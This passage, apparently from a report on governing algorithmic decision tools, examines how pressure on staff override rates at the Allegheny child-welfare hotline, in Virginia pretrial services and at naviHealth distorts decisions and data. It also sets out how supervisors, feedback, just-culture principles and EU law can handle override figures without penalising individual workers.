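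These officers overrode the tool partly to avoid blame. If a manager limits them to a few overrides, they may save those for the cases most likely to reach the newspapers, and accept the tool's advice in ordinary cases where they know something useful.

### What Allegheny's staff said about pressure

Kawakami and colleagues found that staff at the Allegheny hotline felt pressured even though nobody had told them of a target. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the default decision to investigate. Staff didn't know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but they thought they had exceeded an unspoken limit in some months.

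Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes followed the score against their own judgement. One supervisor described helping screeners decide what to do when a high score came with an allegation that raised no safety concerns, "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Staff who felt no pressure to follow the score still suspected such pressure when a colleague sided with it.

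Having to explain overrides in writing gave workers another reason to agree with the tool. Its designers wanted this step to make people stop and think, and to collect feedback on scores that might be wrong. Workers found it tedious and often got no reply. Some found the replies they did get dismissive or even hostile, and a few stopped giving feedback. Workers believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had.

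The pressure also affected caseworkers. One supervisor said that caseworkers had complained about having to investigate families the supervisor would have preferred to leave alone. The supervisor couldn't easily explain the decisions to investigate, because caseworkers don't see the scores.

The interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors show that a manager can create pressure by discussing a number without saying what it is for. The monthly meetings may still have had a good purpose, and the pressure did not stop staff from overriding. They still closed about 18% of child-episodes whose default was to investigate.

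### Departures that never appear as overrides

Staff who disagree with a tool can say so without overriding it. Under Virginia's guidelines, pretrial officers should override no more than 15% of the tool's recommendations. Riley points out that officers can avoid exceeding this limit by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances to the court without changing the recommendation. The state's records then show agreement with the tool, even though the judge has heard the officer's view.

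Officers can also change the recommendation by changing the information they enter. One officer told Riley that when a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, the officer would alter the answers on employment or drug history to see whether the result changed. It usually didn't. When it did, the officer sometimes kept the new answer if it seemed legitimate.

Interpretation is hard to distinguish from manipulation. In one office, an officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, while a colleague required 30 and excluded odd jobs. The manual's guidance on a history of drug abuse mentions treatment "in the past" without saying how long ago. An officer could choose the answer that leads to the preferred recommendation without writing anything clearly false.

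Suppose an officer has 200 cases and disagrees with the tool in 50 of them. The officer formally overrides 30, writes a persuasive note in 12 and adjusts the answers in eight. The state sees an override rate of 15%, which is at the limit, although the officer disagreed with the tool's original advice in 25% of cases.

Allegheny County had foreseen part of this problem and told staff little about how the score worked, so that they couldn't manipulate it. Staff still reran the score with altered data, for instance with and without a particular family member. One worker believed that the type of allegation affected the score, and avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering data if they thought that would raise the score unfairly.

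None of this shows how common workarounds are, or how many a limit causes. Some of the Allegheny experiments were done out of curiosity, and Riley doesn't say that officers changed answers because of the 15% limit. Removing the formal override doesn't eliminate workarounds. In one place without an override policy, the head of pretrial services brought cake to the judges' meetings and arranged for supervisors' written accounts to go into the court file.

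### naviHealth's length-of-stay targets

A dispute in American health insurance involves allegations of intense pressure to match a prediction. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, manages nursing-home care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older people. Its software, nH Predict, compares each patient with six million others in a database to predict how long the patient will need to stay.

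Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated naviHealth in 2023 for STAT, a health news outlet, in articles collected on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. According to internal documents they obtained, the company's 2022 target for case managers was to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023 it tightened this to less than 1%. The company applied the target to the total days for all of a case manager's patients, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay for a total of no more than 101.

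Former employees told STAT that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. Others said managers asked why patients weren't ready to leave on the predicted date and what staff could have done to discharge them on time.

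A 1% margin is tiny compared with how much recovery times vary. Suppose a case manager has 30 patients a month, their predicted stays average 17 days, and their actual stays differ from the predictions with a standard deviation of eight days. Even if the predictions were right on average and every patient left at the right time, the case manager would miss the target in about 45% of months by chance alone.

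UnitedHealth rejected as false the claim that it encouraged employees to use the tool to deny care. It said that medical directors made adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria. It also said that the target was one of several measures, and that it didn't apply the target to individual patients or judge staff by it alone. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) adds that care coordinators can approve coverage but can't deny it. If they can't tell whether a patient qualifies, they refer the case to a doctor, who reviews it individually.

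This is an important defence, but the target could still have affected decisions. Coordinators choose which stays to approve and which to refer to a doctor. If an approval could push them over 1%, they have a reason to refer a case they would otherwise have approved. Evidence is needed to establish whether this happened often.

Patients and the estates of deceased patients sued in November 2023. The complaint says that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, a figure often repeated online as the tool's error rate. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, as Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials could be much lower than 90%.

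The judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. Those two claims depend on whether the company kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations on this kind of care. Those records could show whether the target affected people's jobs as former employees describe.

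The court has not decided whether the allegations are true. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. Under that timetable, the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027.

### How pressure spoils the figures

Pressure can make override statistics look better while decisions get worse. In the earlier example, 48 of the 60 overrides were right before the penalty (80%), and 27 of the 30 were right afterwards (90%), because the screeners had stopped making the overrides they were less sure of. A manager who had experts review the overrides would see fewer overrides and a higher share of correct ones, and might conclude that the pressure had worked. The 21 extra needless investigations would be among the agreements, which the manager might not check.

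The manager would also learn less about the tool, because workers would make fewer of the overrides that reveal its faults. McLaughlin and Spiess describe the general problem as a loss of private information. If a screener knows that an aunt has moved in but investigates anyway for fear of blame, the manager can't tell from the log that the tool missed something.

Predictions can appear accurate because staff enforce them. Suppose a group of patients would need an average of 20 days in a nursing home, but the software predicts 17 and staff work hard to meet that date. If the patients leave after 17.1 days on average, an analyst comparing predicted and actual stays would find the prediction accurate to within 1%, although the patients went home almost three days early.

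If developers then train a new model on those records, it will predict that such patients need about 17 days. Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that length of stay is not "some biological variable". It also depends on whether patients have family support and can afford to stay, so a model trained on past stays reproduces those inequalities. Pressure to meet the model's predictions would add another influence unrelated to recovery.

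The hotline could make the same mistake if it trained a new tool to imitate staff decisions. The data would include the 30 families that screeners investigated only because of the penalty. The tool would learn to recommend investigating similar families, and screeners under the same pressure would agree. Training on later outcomes would avoid copying the decisions directly, but the extra investigations could still affect what the agency records about those families.

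Altered inputs also distort the data that developers use to revise the model. If officers record some unemployed defendants as employed to get them a recommendation for release, the data will understate any real difference in outcomes between employed and unemployed defendants. Developers might then drop employment from the model because it no longer seemed to predict anything.

These effects on later models follow from how developers train them, but none of the studies described here tracked a model through retraining. The size of the effects would depend on how many decisions the pressure changed.

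### The case for holding people to account

Some organisations have good reason to worry about who overrides and why. BankersOnline's *OCC Issues Guidance On Credit Scoring*, a 1997 article for bank compliance staff, has a section headed "Stop Overrides". It advises banks to track overrides by department and loan officer, and to look out for officers who don't trust the system. The OCC's own advice was less pointed, telling banks to track overrides by reason.

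The article's strongest argument is about discrimination. OCC examiners looked for it by comparing similar applicants, but a record of who made each exception could also show whether one officer made exceptions mostly for certain kinds of customer.

But a count of each officer's overrides can't distinguish favouritism from useful knowledge. An officer who often overrides may be helping friends, or may serve many customers with large deposits that the score ignores. The article partly concedes this: "If they really do know better than the system, the system doesn't work!" An officer who knows about the count could also avoid it by helping a favoured applicant get past the cutoff without an override.

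The best evidence for discouraging overrides comes from hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could still choose applicants with worse results over those with better ones. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who did this more often hired people who left sooner. If the managers had mostly been using good private information, their hires should have stayed longer, so many seem to have been biased or mistaken.

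This challenges the idea that overrides deserve protection, as does the finding that most bail judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it. The result of the hotline example can also reverse. Suppose screeners are just as confident as before, but their estimates for the 150 uncertain families are worthless, and each of those families has a 50% chance of needing an investigation. Of the 60 closures, 30 are now mistakes. Halving the number of closures prevents 15 mistakes and adds 15 needless investigations, which reduces total harm by 15 (15 × 3 − 15 × 2). In the original example, where screeners judged risk well, the same pressure increased harm by 15.

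A firm with strong evidence that its managers' exceptions make results worse has a case for restricting them, but the override rate alone doesn't provide that evidence. The rate was informative in Hoffman, Kahn and Li's hiring study because the researchers could compare it with how long people stayed in the job. In the bail study, better and worse judges had similar rates. The hiring managers were also free to make exceptions. If a firm punished exceptions, managers might hide them, and the rate might no longer indicate who hires badly.

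People harmed by a bad override also have a claim to accountability. A defendant who stays in jail because an officer was worried about appearances deserves an explanation, and hearing that the officer overrides only 8% of recommendations would be no comfort. A nursing-home patient sent home too early because staff followed a prediction deserves an explanation too, but an organisation that questions only the people who override would have nobody to give it.

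Judging officers by their override rate can make their decisions harder to challenge. In Virginia, an officer who formally overrides the tool must give the court a written reason, which a defence lawyer can dispute. If the officer instead changes an answer about employment to get a different recommendation, the result appears to come from the tool, and the lawyer may never know there was a decision to challenge.

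## How can supervisors act on the figures without penalising individuals?

When an override rate changes, a supervisor should check the data first, then the tool, and then policy, workload and training. After that, the supervisor should read a sample of cases before looking at individual practice. A fault in the log or a new version of the tool can shift every screener's figures at once, and a supervisor who starts by comparing 25 people will often find someone whose figures look odd by chance.

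This order is also fairer to staff. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Elish. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. In Elish's comparison, the person working with an automated system protects the system by taking the blame when it fails.

### When restrictive overrides rise from 10% to 18%

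Suppose the county installs a new version of the tool in early January. From October to December, the tool advised against investigating 700 referrals, and staff investigated 70 of them (10%). From January to March, the tool again advises against investigating 700, and staff investigate 126 (18%). If only chance were involved, the rate would usually stay between 8% and 12%, so something has probably changed.

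The data lead checks the log first and finds that, for the first three weeks, it stored the new version's advice while screeners still saw the old version's. In 12 of the 126 cases recorded as overrides, the screener had actually followed the advice they saw, which was to investigate. Without those cases, the count is 114 of 688, or 17%. This finding justifies correcting the log and reissuing the figure.

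Next, the data lead runs the old version on the same 688 referrals. It would have advised investigating 50 of them, of which staff investigated 32 and closed 18. Most of the 50 concern babies, and the new version no longer receives records from the maternity hospital. The 32 overrides therefore reflect a change in the tool's advice, and the supervisor can justify going back to the old version until the supplier repairs the new one. Someone should read the 18 closed referrals the same day, because the missing records may have led both the tool and the screener to underestimate the danger.

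The developers might have lowered the scores on purpose because the old version exaggerated the risk to babies. If experienced reviewers agreed with the new advice in most of the 50 cases, the supervisor should explain the change to staff rather than reverse it.

Whoever makes these checks needs the power to act on what they find. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers must be able to recognise a problem and do something about it. A data lead who notices the missing hospital records but can only email the supplier lacks the power to correct the problem.

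A policy change explains some of the remaining increase. Since February, the county has required an investigation whenever a police officer makes the report, which has added nine overrides. The supervisor has good reason to list these separately and ask the supplier to build the rule into the recommendation. Subtracting the 32 and the nine from 114 leaves 73 overrides, compared with 70 the quarter before. The increase gives the supervisor no reason to look at any individual screener.

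If 110 had remained instead of 73, the supervisor would have had to look further:

| Where the extra overrides are | Possible explanation | What this would justify |
|---|---|---|
| All teams, in the weeks after news of a child's death | Staff have become more cautious | Discussing the threshold with everyone, and second opinions on close calls |
| Shifts with unfilled posts | Screeners have no time to ring a teacher back, so they investigate to be safe | More staff on those shifts |
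| Recently hired screeners | Their training used examples from the old version | Revising the course |
| One team | A local service has closed, or the team has its own habits | Meeting the team to find out which |
| A few people, after allowing for case mix and chance | Individual practice, or differences between cases that nobody recorded | Reading their files alongside colleagues' files |

Before the supervisor accepts any explanation, two experienced reviewers should read some of the cases. They could take 30 of the 114 overrides and 30 of the 574 referrals that staff closed on the tool's advice, and judge each file before seeing the score or the decision. Suppose they would have investigated 24 of the 30 overrides and one of the 30 closures. Scaling those results to all the cases suggests that staff caught about 91 of the tool's errors and missed about 19. If the reviewers would have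 investigated eight of the closures instead of one, the estimate of missed errors rises to about 153.

These estimates are rough, but the higher number of missed errors would justify having a second person check closures, even if the supplier had already repaired the tool.

### When the rate falls to 1%

Suppose instead that staff override 3 of 300 recommendations to investigate and 7 of 700 recommendations not to. Both rates have fallen to 1%, which regulators might see as a sign of token review.

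The data may be wrong here too. According to the log, staff opened 304 investigations (300 − 3 + 7). If the investigators' own records show 345, the log is missing some decisions. The new version may fill in the decision box with the recommendation and save it unless the screener changes it. If so, it would be worth repairing the form and recovering the real decisions from the investigators' records. The data lead should also check how often screeners reran the tool, since some may be changing the inputs until the advice matches their own view.

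If the log is right, the tool may have improved. A 1% override rate is ideal only if the tool is wrong 1% of the time. If it is still wrong in 130 of 1,000 cases, as in the earlier example, at least 120 families a quarter are getting the wrong decision because staff accepted bad advice. The supervisor needs a new estimate of the tool's error rate before praising staff for the low override rate.

The supervisor should then ask what happens to someone who overrides the tool. Perhaps each override now needs a second signature, or a manager commented on agreement with the tool at a staff meeting. If the signature is discouraging overrides, the supervisor can justify removing it or instead requiring one for a random sample of all decisions. If the time between opening a file and deciding has fallen from 12 minutes to three, the hotline may need more staff.

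Test cases can help supervisors tell whether screeners lack the skill to spot bad recommendations or the freedom to reject them. If screeners catch 60% of planted errors in training but override 1% of recommendations in their daily work, they can probably recognise bad advice, and the supervisor should find out what stops them from rejecting it. If they catch only 15% in training, they need to learn where the tool tends to fail.

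Because there are only ten overrides, reviewers should mostly read cases where screeners agreed with the score. Suppose they read 60 of these 990 cases, chosen at random, and would have decided seven differently. That suggests about 115 wrong decisions among the 990, with a plausible range of roughly 60 to 220. This result would justify asking screeners to record their own view before they see the score, at least until a second review shows an improvement.

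A low override rate would not justify telling staff to override more often, since they could comply by rejecting good advice. It also would not justify singling out screeners who made no overrides. At an override rate of 1%, about two-thirds of screeners with 40 referrals each would have none.

### What feedback can achieve

If the files show that staff should do something differently, the hotline can tell them how they are doing. The best evidence on this comes from healthcare. *Audit and feedback*, a review by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, covers randomised trials of measuring health professionals' work and giving them the results. The latest edition, from 2026, includes 292 trials and analyses evidence up to June 2020.

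Feedback usually helps a little. Across 558 measures of practice, the median gain was 2.7 percentage points in the share of cases that professionals handled as they should. A quarter of the measures showed no gain or got worse, and a quarter improved by 8.6 points or more. An average that gave more weight to larger samples was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). Cochrane rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate. An earlier edition of its review, with 140 trials, found a median gain of 4.3 points, according to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*.

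Feedback seemed to produce larger gains when professionals received data on their own work rather than their team's, and when it compared them with top performers or a benchmark. Comparing them with the average of all their peers made no clear difference. It also helped to involve a respected colleague whom the recipient already knew, to discuss the results rather than just send them, and to agree on specific steps.

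Most of these findings come from comparing trials that differed in many other ways, so they are less certain than the overall effect. For example, repeated feedback was linked to smaller gains in the latest edition but larger gains in the earlier one. Hospitals may repeat feedback mainly when a problem is hard to fix, which could explain the smaller gains.

The trials measured how often professionals did what they were supposed to do, but staff aren't supposed to override at any particular rate. The hotline should therefore give feedback on something staff clearly ought to do, such as opening a family's earlier referrals before deciding. If staff do this in 70% of cases, feedback might raise the figure to between 73% and 76%, which means they would check earlier referrals in 27 to 62 more cases a quarter. That is worth having, but it wouldn't make up for missing hospital records.

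Screeners can get individual feedback without being ranked. A screener might learn privately that they opened the earlier referrals in 28 of 40 cases, while the hotline's most thorough screeners did so in 38. A colleague could then review some of the other 12 files with them to find out whether the records were slow to load or the screener thought the earlier referrals didn't matter.

### Error, risky habits and recklessness

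Reading files will sometimes turn up a bad decision by a particular person. Airlines and hospitals have a set of principles for responding to such decisions, known as "just culture". The aim is to avoid punishing people for honest mistakes without tolerating gross negligence or deliberate harm. Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, distinguish three kinds of behaviour, which could look like this at the hotline:

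- **Honest error:** A screener confuses two families with the same surname and closes the wrong referral. The hotline supports the screener and changes the screen so that addresses are easier to see.
- **At-risk behaviour:** A screener has stopped opening old records when the score is low, because nothing has ever gone wrong. The supervisor explains the danger, and checks whether the whole team does the same and whether the workload encourages it.
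- **Reckless behaviour:** A screener knows that a caller has reported a serious injury, but closes the referral unread in order to leave early. This may call for discipline.

The result for the child could be equally bad in all three cases. The cases differ in what the screener knew and whether they consciously took an unjustifiable risk, and an override rate contains no information about either.

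People often disagree about how to apply these categories. Lorenzo and colleagues showed short videos of unsafe care to 449 health professionals, managers and public representatives in Spain. Participants chose the same category as the researchers only 48.4% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from random guessing. Agreement was highest for reckless behaviour, at 67.4%. The researchers' answers were also judgements, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a participant was wrong. But the disagreement suggests that how a screener is treated could depend on which manager reviews the case.

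None of the videos showed a death, because the researchers didn't want the severity of the outcome to sway participants, but a real supervisor may know that a child died. McCarthy (2025), in *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care*, notes that harm may become apparent within minutes in a hospital but take years in residential or community care. Whenever the harm appears, two people who don't know about it should classify the behaviour, as in the expert reviews described earlier.

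Evidence that just culture makes organisations safer is thin. None of the 44 studies in *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a 2026 systematic review, followed staff over time to see how an organisation's response affected the number of incidents they reported or their willingness to speak up. *Psychological safety and patient safety* reviews nine studies of whether patients are safer where staff feel able to speak up. Five found a significant relationship, but the reviewers could draw no clear conclusion. One difficulty is that a team may report many problems either because its members trust one another or because they don't, so a count of reports is as ambiguous as an override rate.

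Some critics think just culture is still too punitive. According to *Restorative Just Culture*, the flowcharts managers use to decide culpability typically lead to warnings and suspensions. The restorative alternative starts by asking who was harmed, what they need and who should provide it. At the hotline, this would mean attending to the family and the screener before deciding on blame. At present, the case for just culture rests more on fairness than on measured improvements in safety.

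### Safeguards for staff

The hotline should put the purpose of its override data in writing before it starts producing reports. Two or three sentences are enough:

*We use override data to find faults in the tool, our forms and our procedures. We do not set override targets, rank staff by their overrides, or use override rates to decide pay, promotion or discipline. If we find evidence of dishonesty or deliberate disregard for a child's safety, we will use the ordinary disciplinary procedure.*

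The last sentence matters because supervisors would have to break a promise never to use case data in discipline the first time a screener falsified a record. Staff would then have reason to doubt the other promises too.

Separating the reports from appraisals is harder when the same supervisor handles both. The *Just Culture Assessment Framework* from the HSE, Ireland's public health service, recommends keeping incident investigations apart from line management so that staff don't see them as performance reviews. In a small hotline, supervisors could read files from each other's teams. Personal feedback should go only to the screener, who can choose whether to discuss it with their own manager.

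Staff should also help to interpret the figures. The screeners might have explained the January rise within a week, because they had noticed that babies were getting low scores. McCarthy describes the after-action review, a type of meeting that Irish hospitals and community services use to discuss an event. Participants speak as equals and answer four questions: what they expected to happen, what happened, why the two differed and what they have learned. For the hotline, the first two answers would be "about 10%" and "18%", and the screeners would provide most of the answers to the other two questions.

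Finally, the hotline should tell staff what it changed as a result. Some Allegheny workers stopped giving feedback on scores when nobody answered, and a short note each quarter could prevent this. It might say, "You told us that scores for babies looked too low. Hospital records were missing, so we returned to the old version on 14 April and reread 18 closed referrals." The note should also list the requests that the hotline turned down and explain why.

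### What EU law requires and forbids

The EU's AI Act puts duties on "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system. The strictest duties concern high-risk systems, including those that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits or assess creditworthiness. A child-protection tool that recommends investigations may fall outside the benefits category, because an investigation is not a benefit that people apply for, so a hotline in the EU would need legal advice on this point.

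The European Commission's *Article 26* lists what deployers of high-risk systems must do. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Before using a high-risk system in the workplace, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives.

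These duties take effect on 2 December 2027 for the types of system described here, under an EU amending regulation available on EUR-Lex. Systems already in use on that date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. All deployers already have a milder duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the regulation specifies that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

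Software that analyses the overrides could be high-risk under the AI Act even if the decision-support tool is not, because the Act puts AI systems that monitor or evaluate workers' performance in that category. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), this applies even if the results don't affect pay. A spreadsheet that divides overrides by recommendations is probably not an AI system, but software that learns to predict which screeners make poor decisions would be.

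The draft guidelines contain examples close to those at the hotline:

| Use of an AI system | Likely position under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Rating or ranking screeners for their managers | High-risk |
| Showing a screener how their work compares with the average, and telling nobody else | Not high-risk |
| Looking for bias in anonymised past decisions, without affecting current ones | Exempt, if treated like the guidelines' example of a hiring audit |
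| Putting existing attendance records into a dashboard for managers, without scores or flags | Exempt |

The Commission published the guidelines for consultation in May 2026, so these positions could change. As drafted, the guidelines would give employers a legal reason to prefer private feedback and anonymised reports. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a manager could not use software designed to detect boredom in a screener's voice.

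Data-protection law covers override logs whether or not the tool uses AI. A log entry that names a screener is personal data about the screener as well as the family. Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis for collecting it, and can rarely rely on consent because staff may not feel free to refuse. The employer must tell staff what it collects and why, collect no more than it needs, and give them access to their own data on request. If the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, the employer must assess its impact first.

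The GDPR also restricts using data for new purposes, so an employer that collected override data to improve the tool can't simply start using it in dismissals. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but that doesn't justify keeping names indefinitely. The hotline could keep names until it has finished checking outcomes and then replace them with codes, or remove them altogether if it no longer needs to link a screener's cases.

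Under German law, a works council, which represents an organisation's employees, must agree before the employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. The courts apply this rule even if the employer doesn't intend to monitor them. Staff councils in German public authorities have similar rights under separate laws. A 2002 EU directive also requires larger businesses to inform and consult employees about major changes to how they work. The AI Act leaves these rights intact, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92*, and allows countries and collective agreements to protect workers further.

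### When to investigate one person

These protections could let a worker discriminate unnoticed. Suppose that in one quarter, the tool advises against investigating ten of a screener's group A families, and the screener investigates six anyway. At the usual override rate of 10%, the screener would have investigated one. The quarterly report would show 30 restrictive overrides for group A instead of 25, a rate of 12%, which is within the 6–14% range expected from chance. A manager reading the report would see nothing wrong, although five extra families may have been investigated needlessly.

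The hotline can look for patterns like this without ranking anyone. An analyst outside line management could compare screeners each quarter, using codes instead of names, and report only results that are very unlikely to occur by chance. If all 25 screeners each had ten such referrals a quarter and a 10% override rate, one of them would reach six overrides in a quarter about once in 70 years. Before starting, the hotline would have to include this check in its written purpose and discuss it with staff representatives.

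The check also requires data on families' race or ethnicity, which has extra protection under the GDPR. The amended AI Act allows deployers to process such data where strictly necessary to find and correct certain biases, under conditions that include tight access controls and deletion once the bias is corrected. An agency should get advice on whether this permission covers bias in its staff's overrides as well as in the tool.

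Even six overrides out of ten would justify only reading the files. The screener might work the shift when police officers make most of their reports, in which case county policy could explain the whole pattern. An inquiry into one person's conduct needs evidence beyond the rate, such as:

- a case note describing a phone call that doesn't appear in the phone records
- a specific complaint from a family or colleague that the files support
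- several pairs of similar families from different groups whom the same screener treated differently
- repeated closures without opening the family's records, when colleagues with the same workload had time to open them
- serious harm to a child after a screener skipped a required step

A false case note is serious enough to justify an inquiry by itself, but one suspicious pair of families is not.

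The hotline shouldn't wait for an inquiry before protecting families. It can reopen a doubtful closure the same day, whoever made it, and have a second person check similar referrals. Correcting a decision doesn't require proof that anyone was at fault. The hotline can act on weak evidence to recheck a referral, but should demand much stronger evidence when someone's job is at stake. This is also the best answer to the fear that protecting workers leaves negligence unaddressed.

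Before the inquiry reaches any conclusion, the screener should know what the concern is, see the files and have a chance to explain them, with a union representative or colleague present if they wish. Reviewers from another team should read the disputed files mixed with similar ones from other screeners, without knowing who wrote which. If they find the same fault in everyone's files, the hotline has a training or workload problem. Someone who took no part in the inquiry should decide what happens next, and the screener should be able to appeal.

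If the screener made an honest error or slipped into a risky habit, support or coaching is usually enough, followed by another look at a few files some months later. An after-action review is the wrong response when evidence points to deliberate discrimination, falsified records or abuse. McCarthy advises passing such cases to the appropriate authority for a full investigation, even if they first come to light in a meeting that was meant to be blame-free. Staff should know about this exception before they attend.
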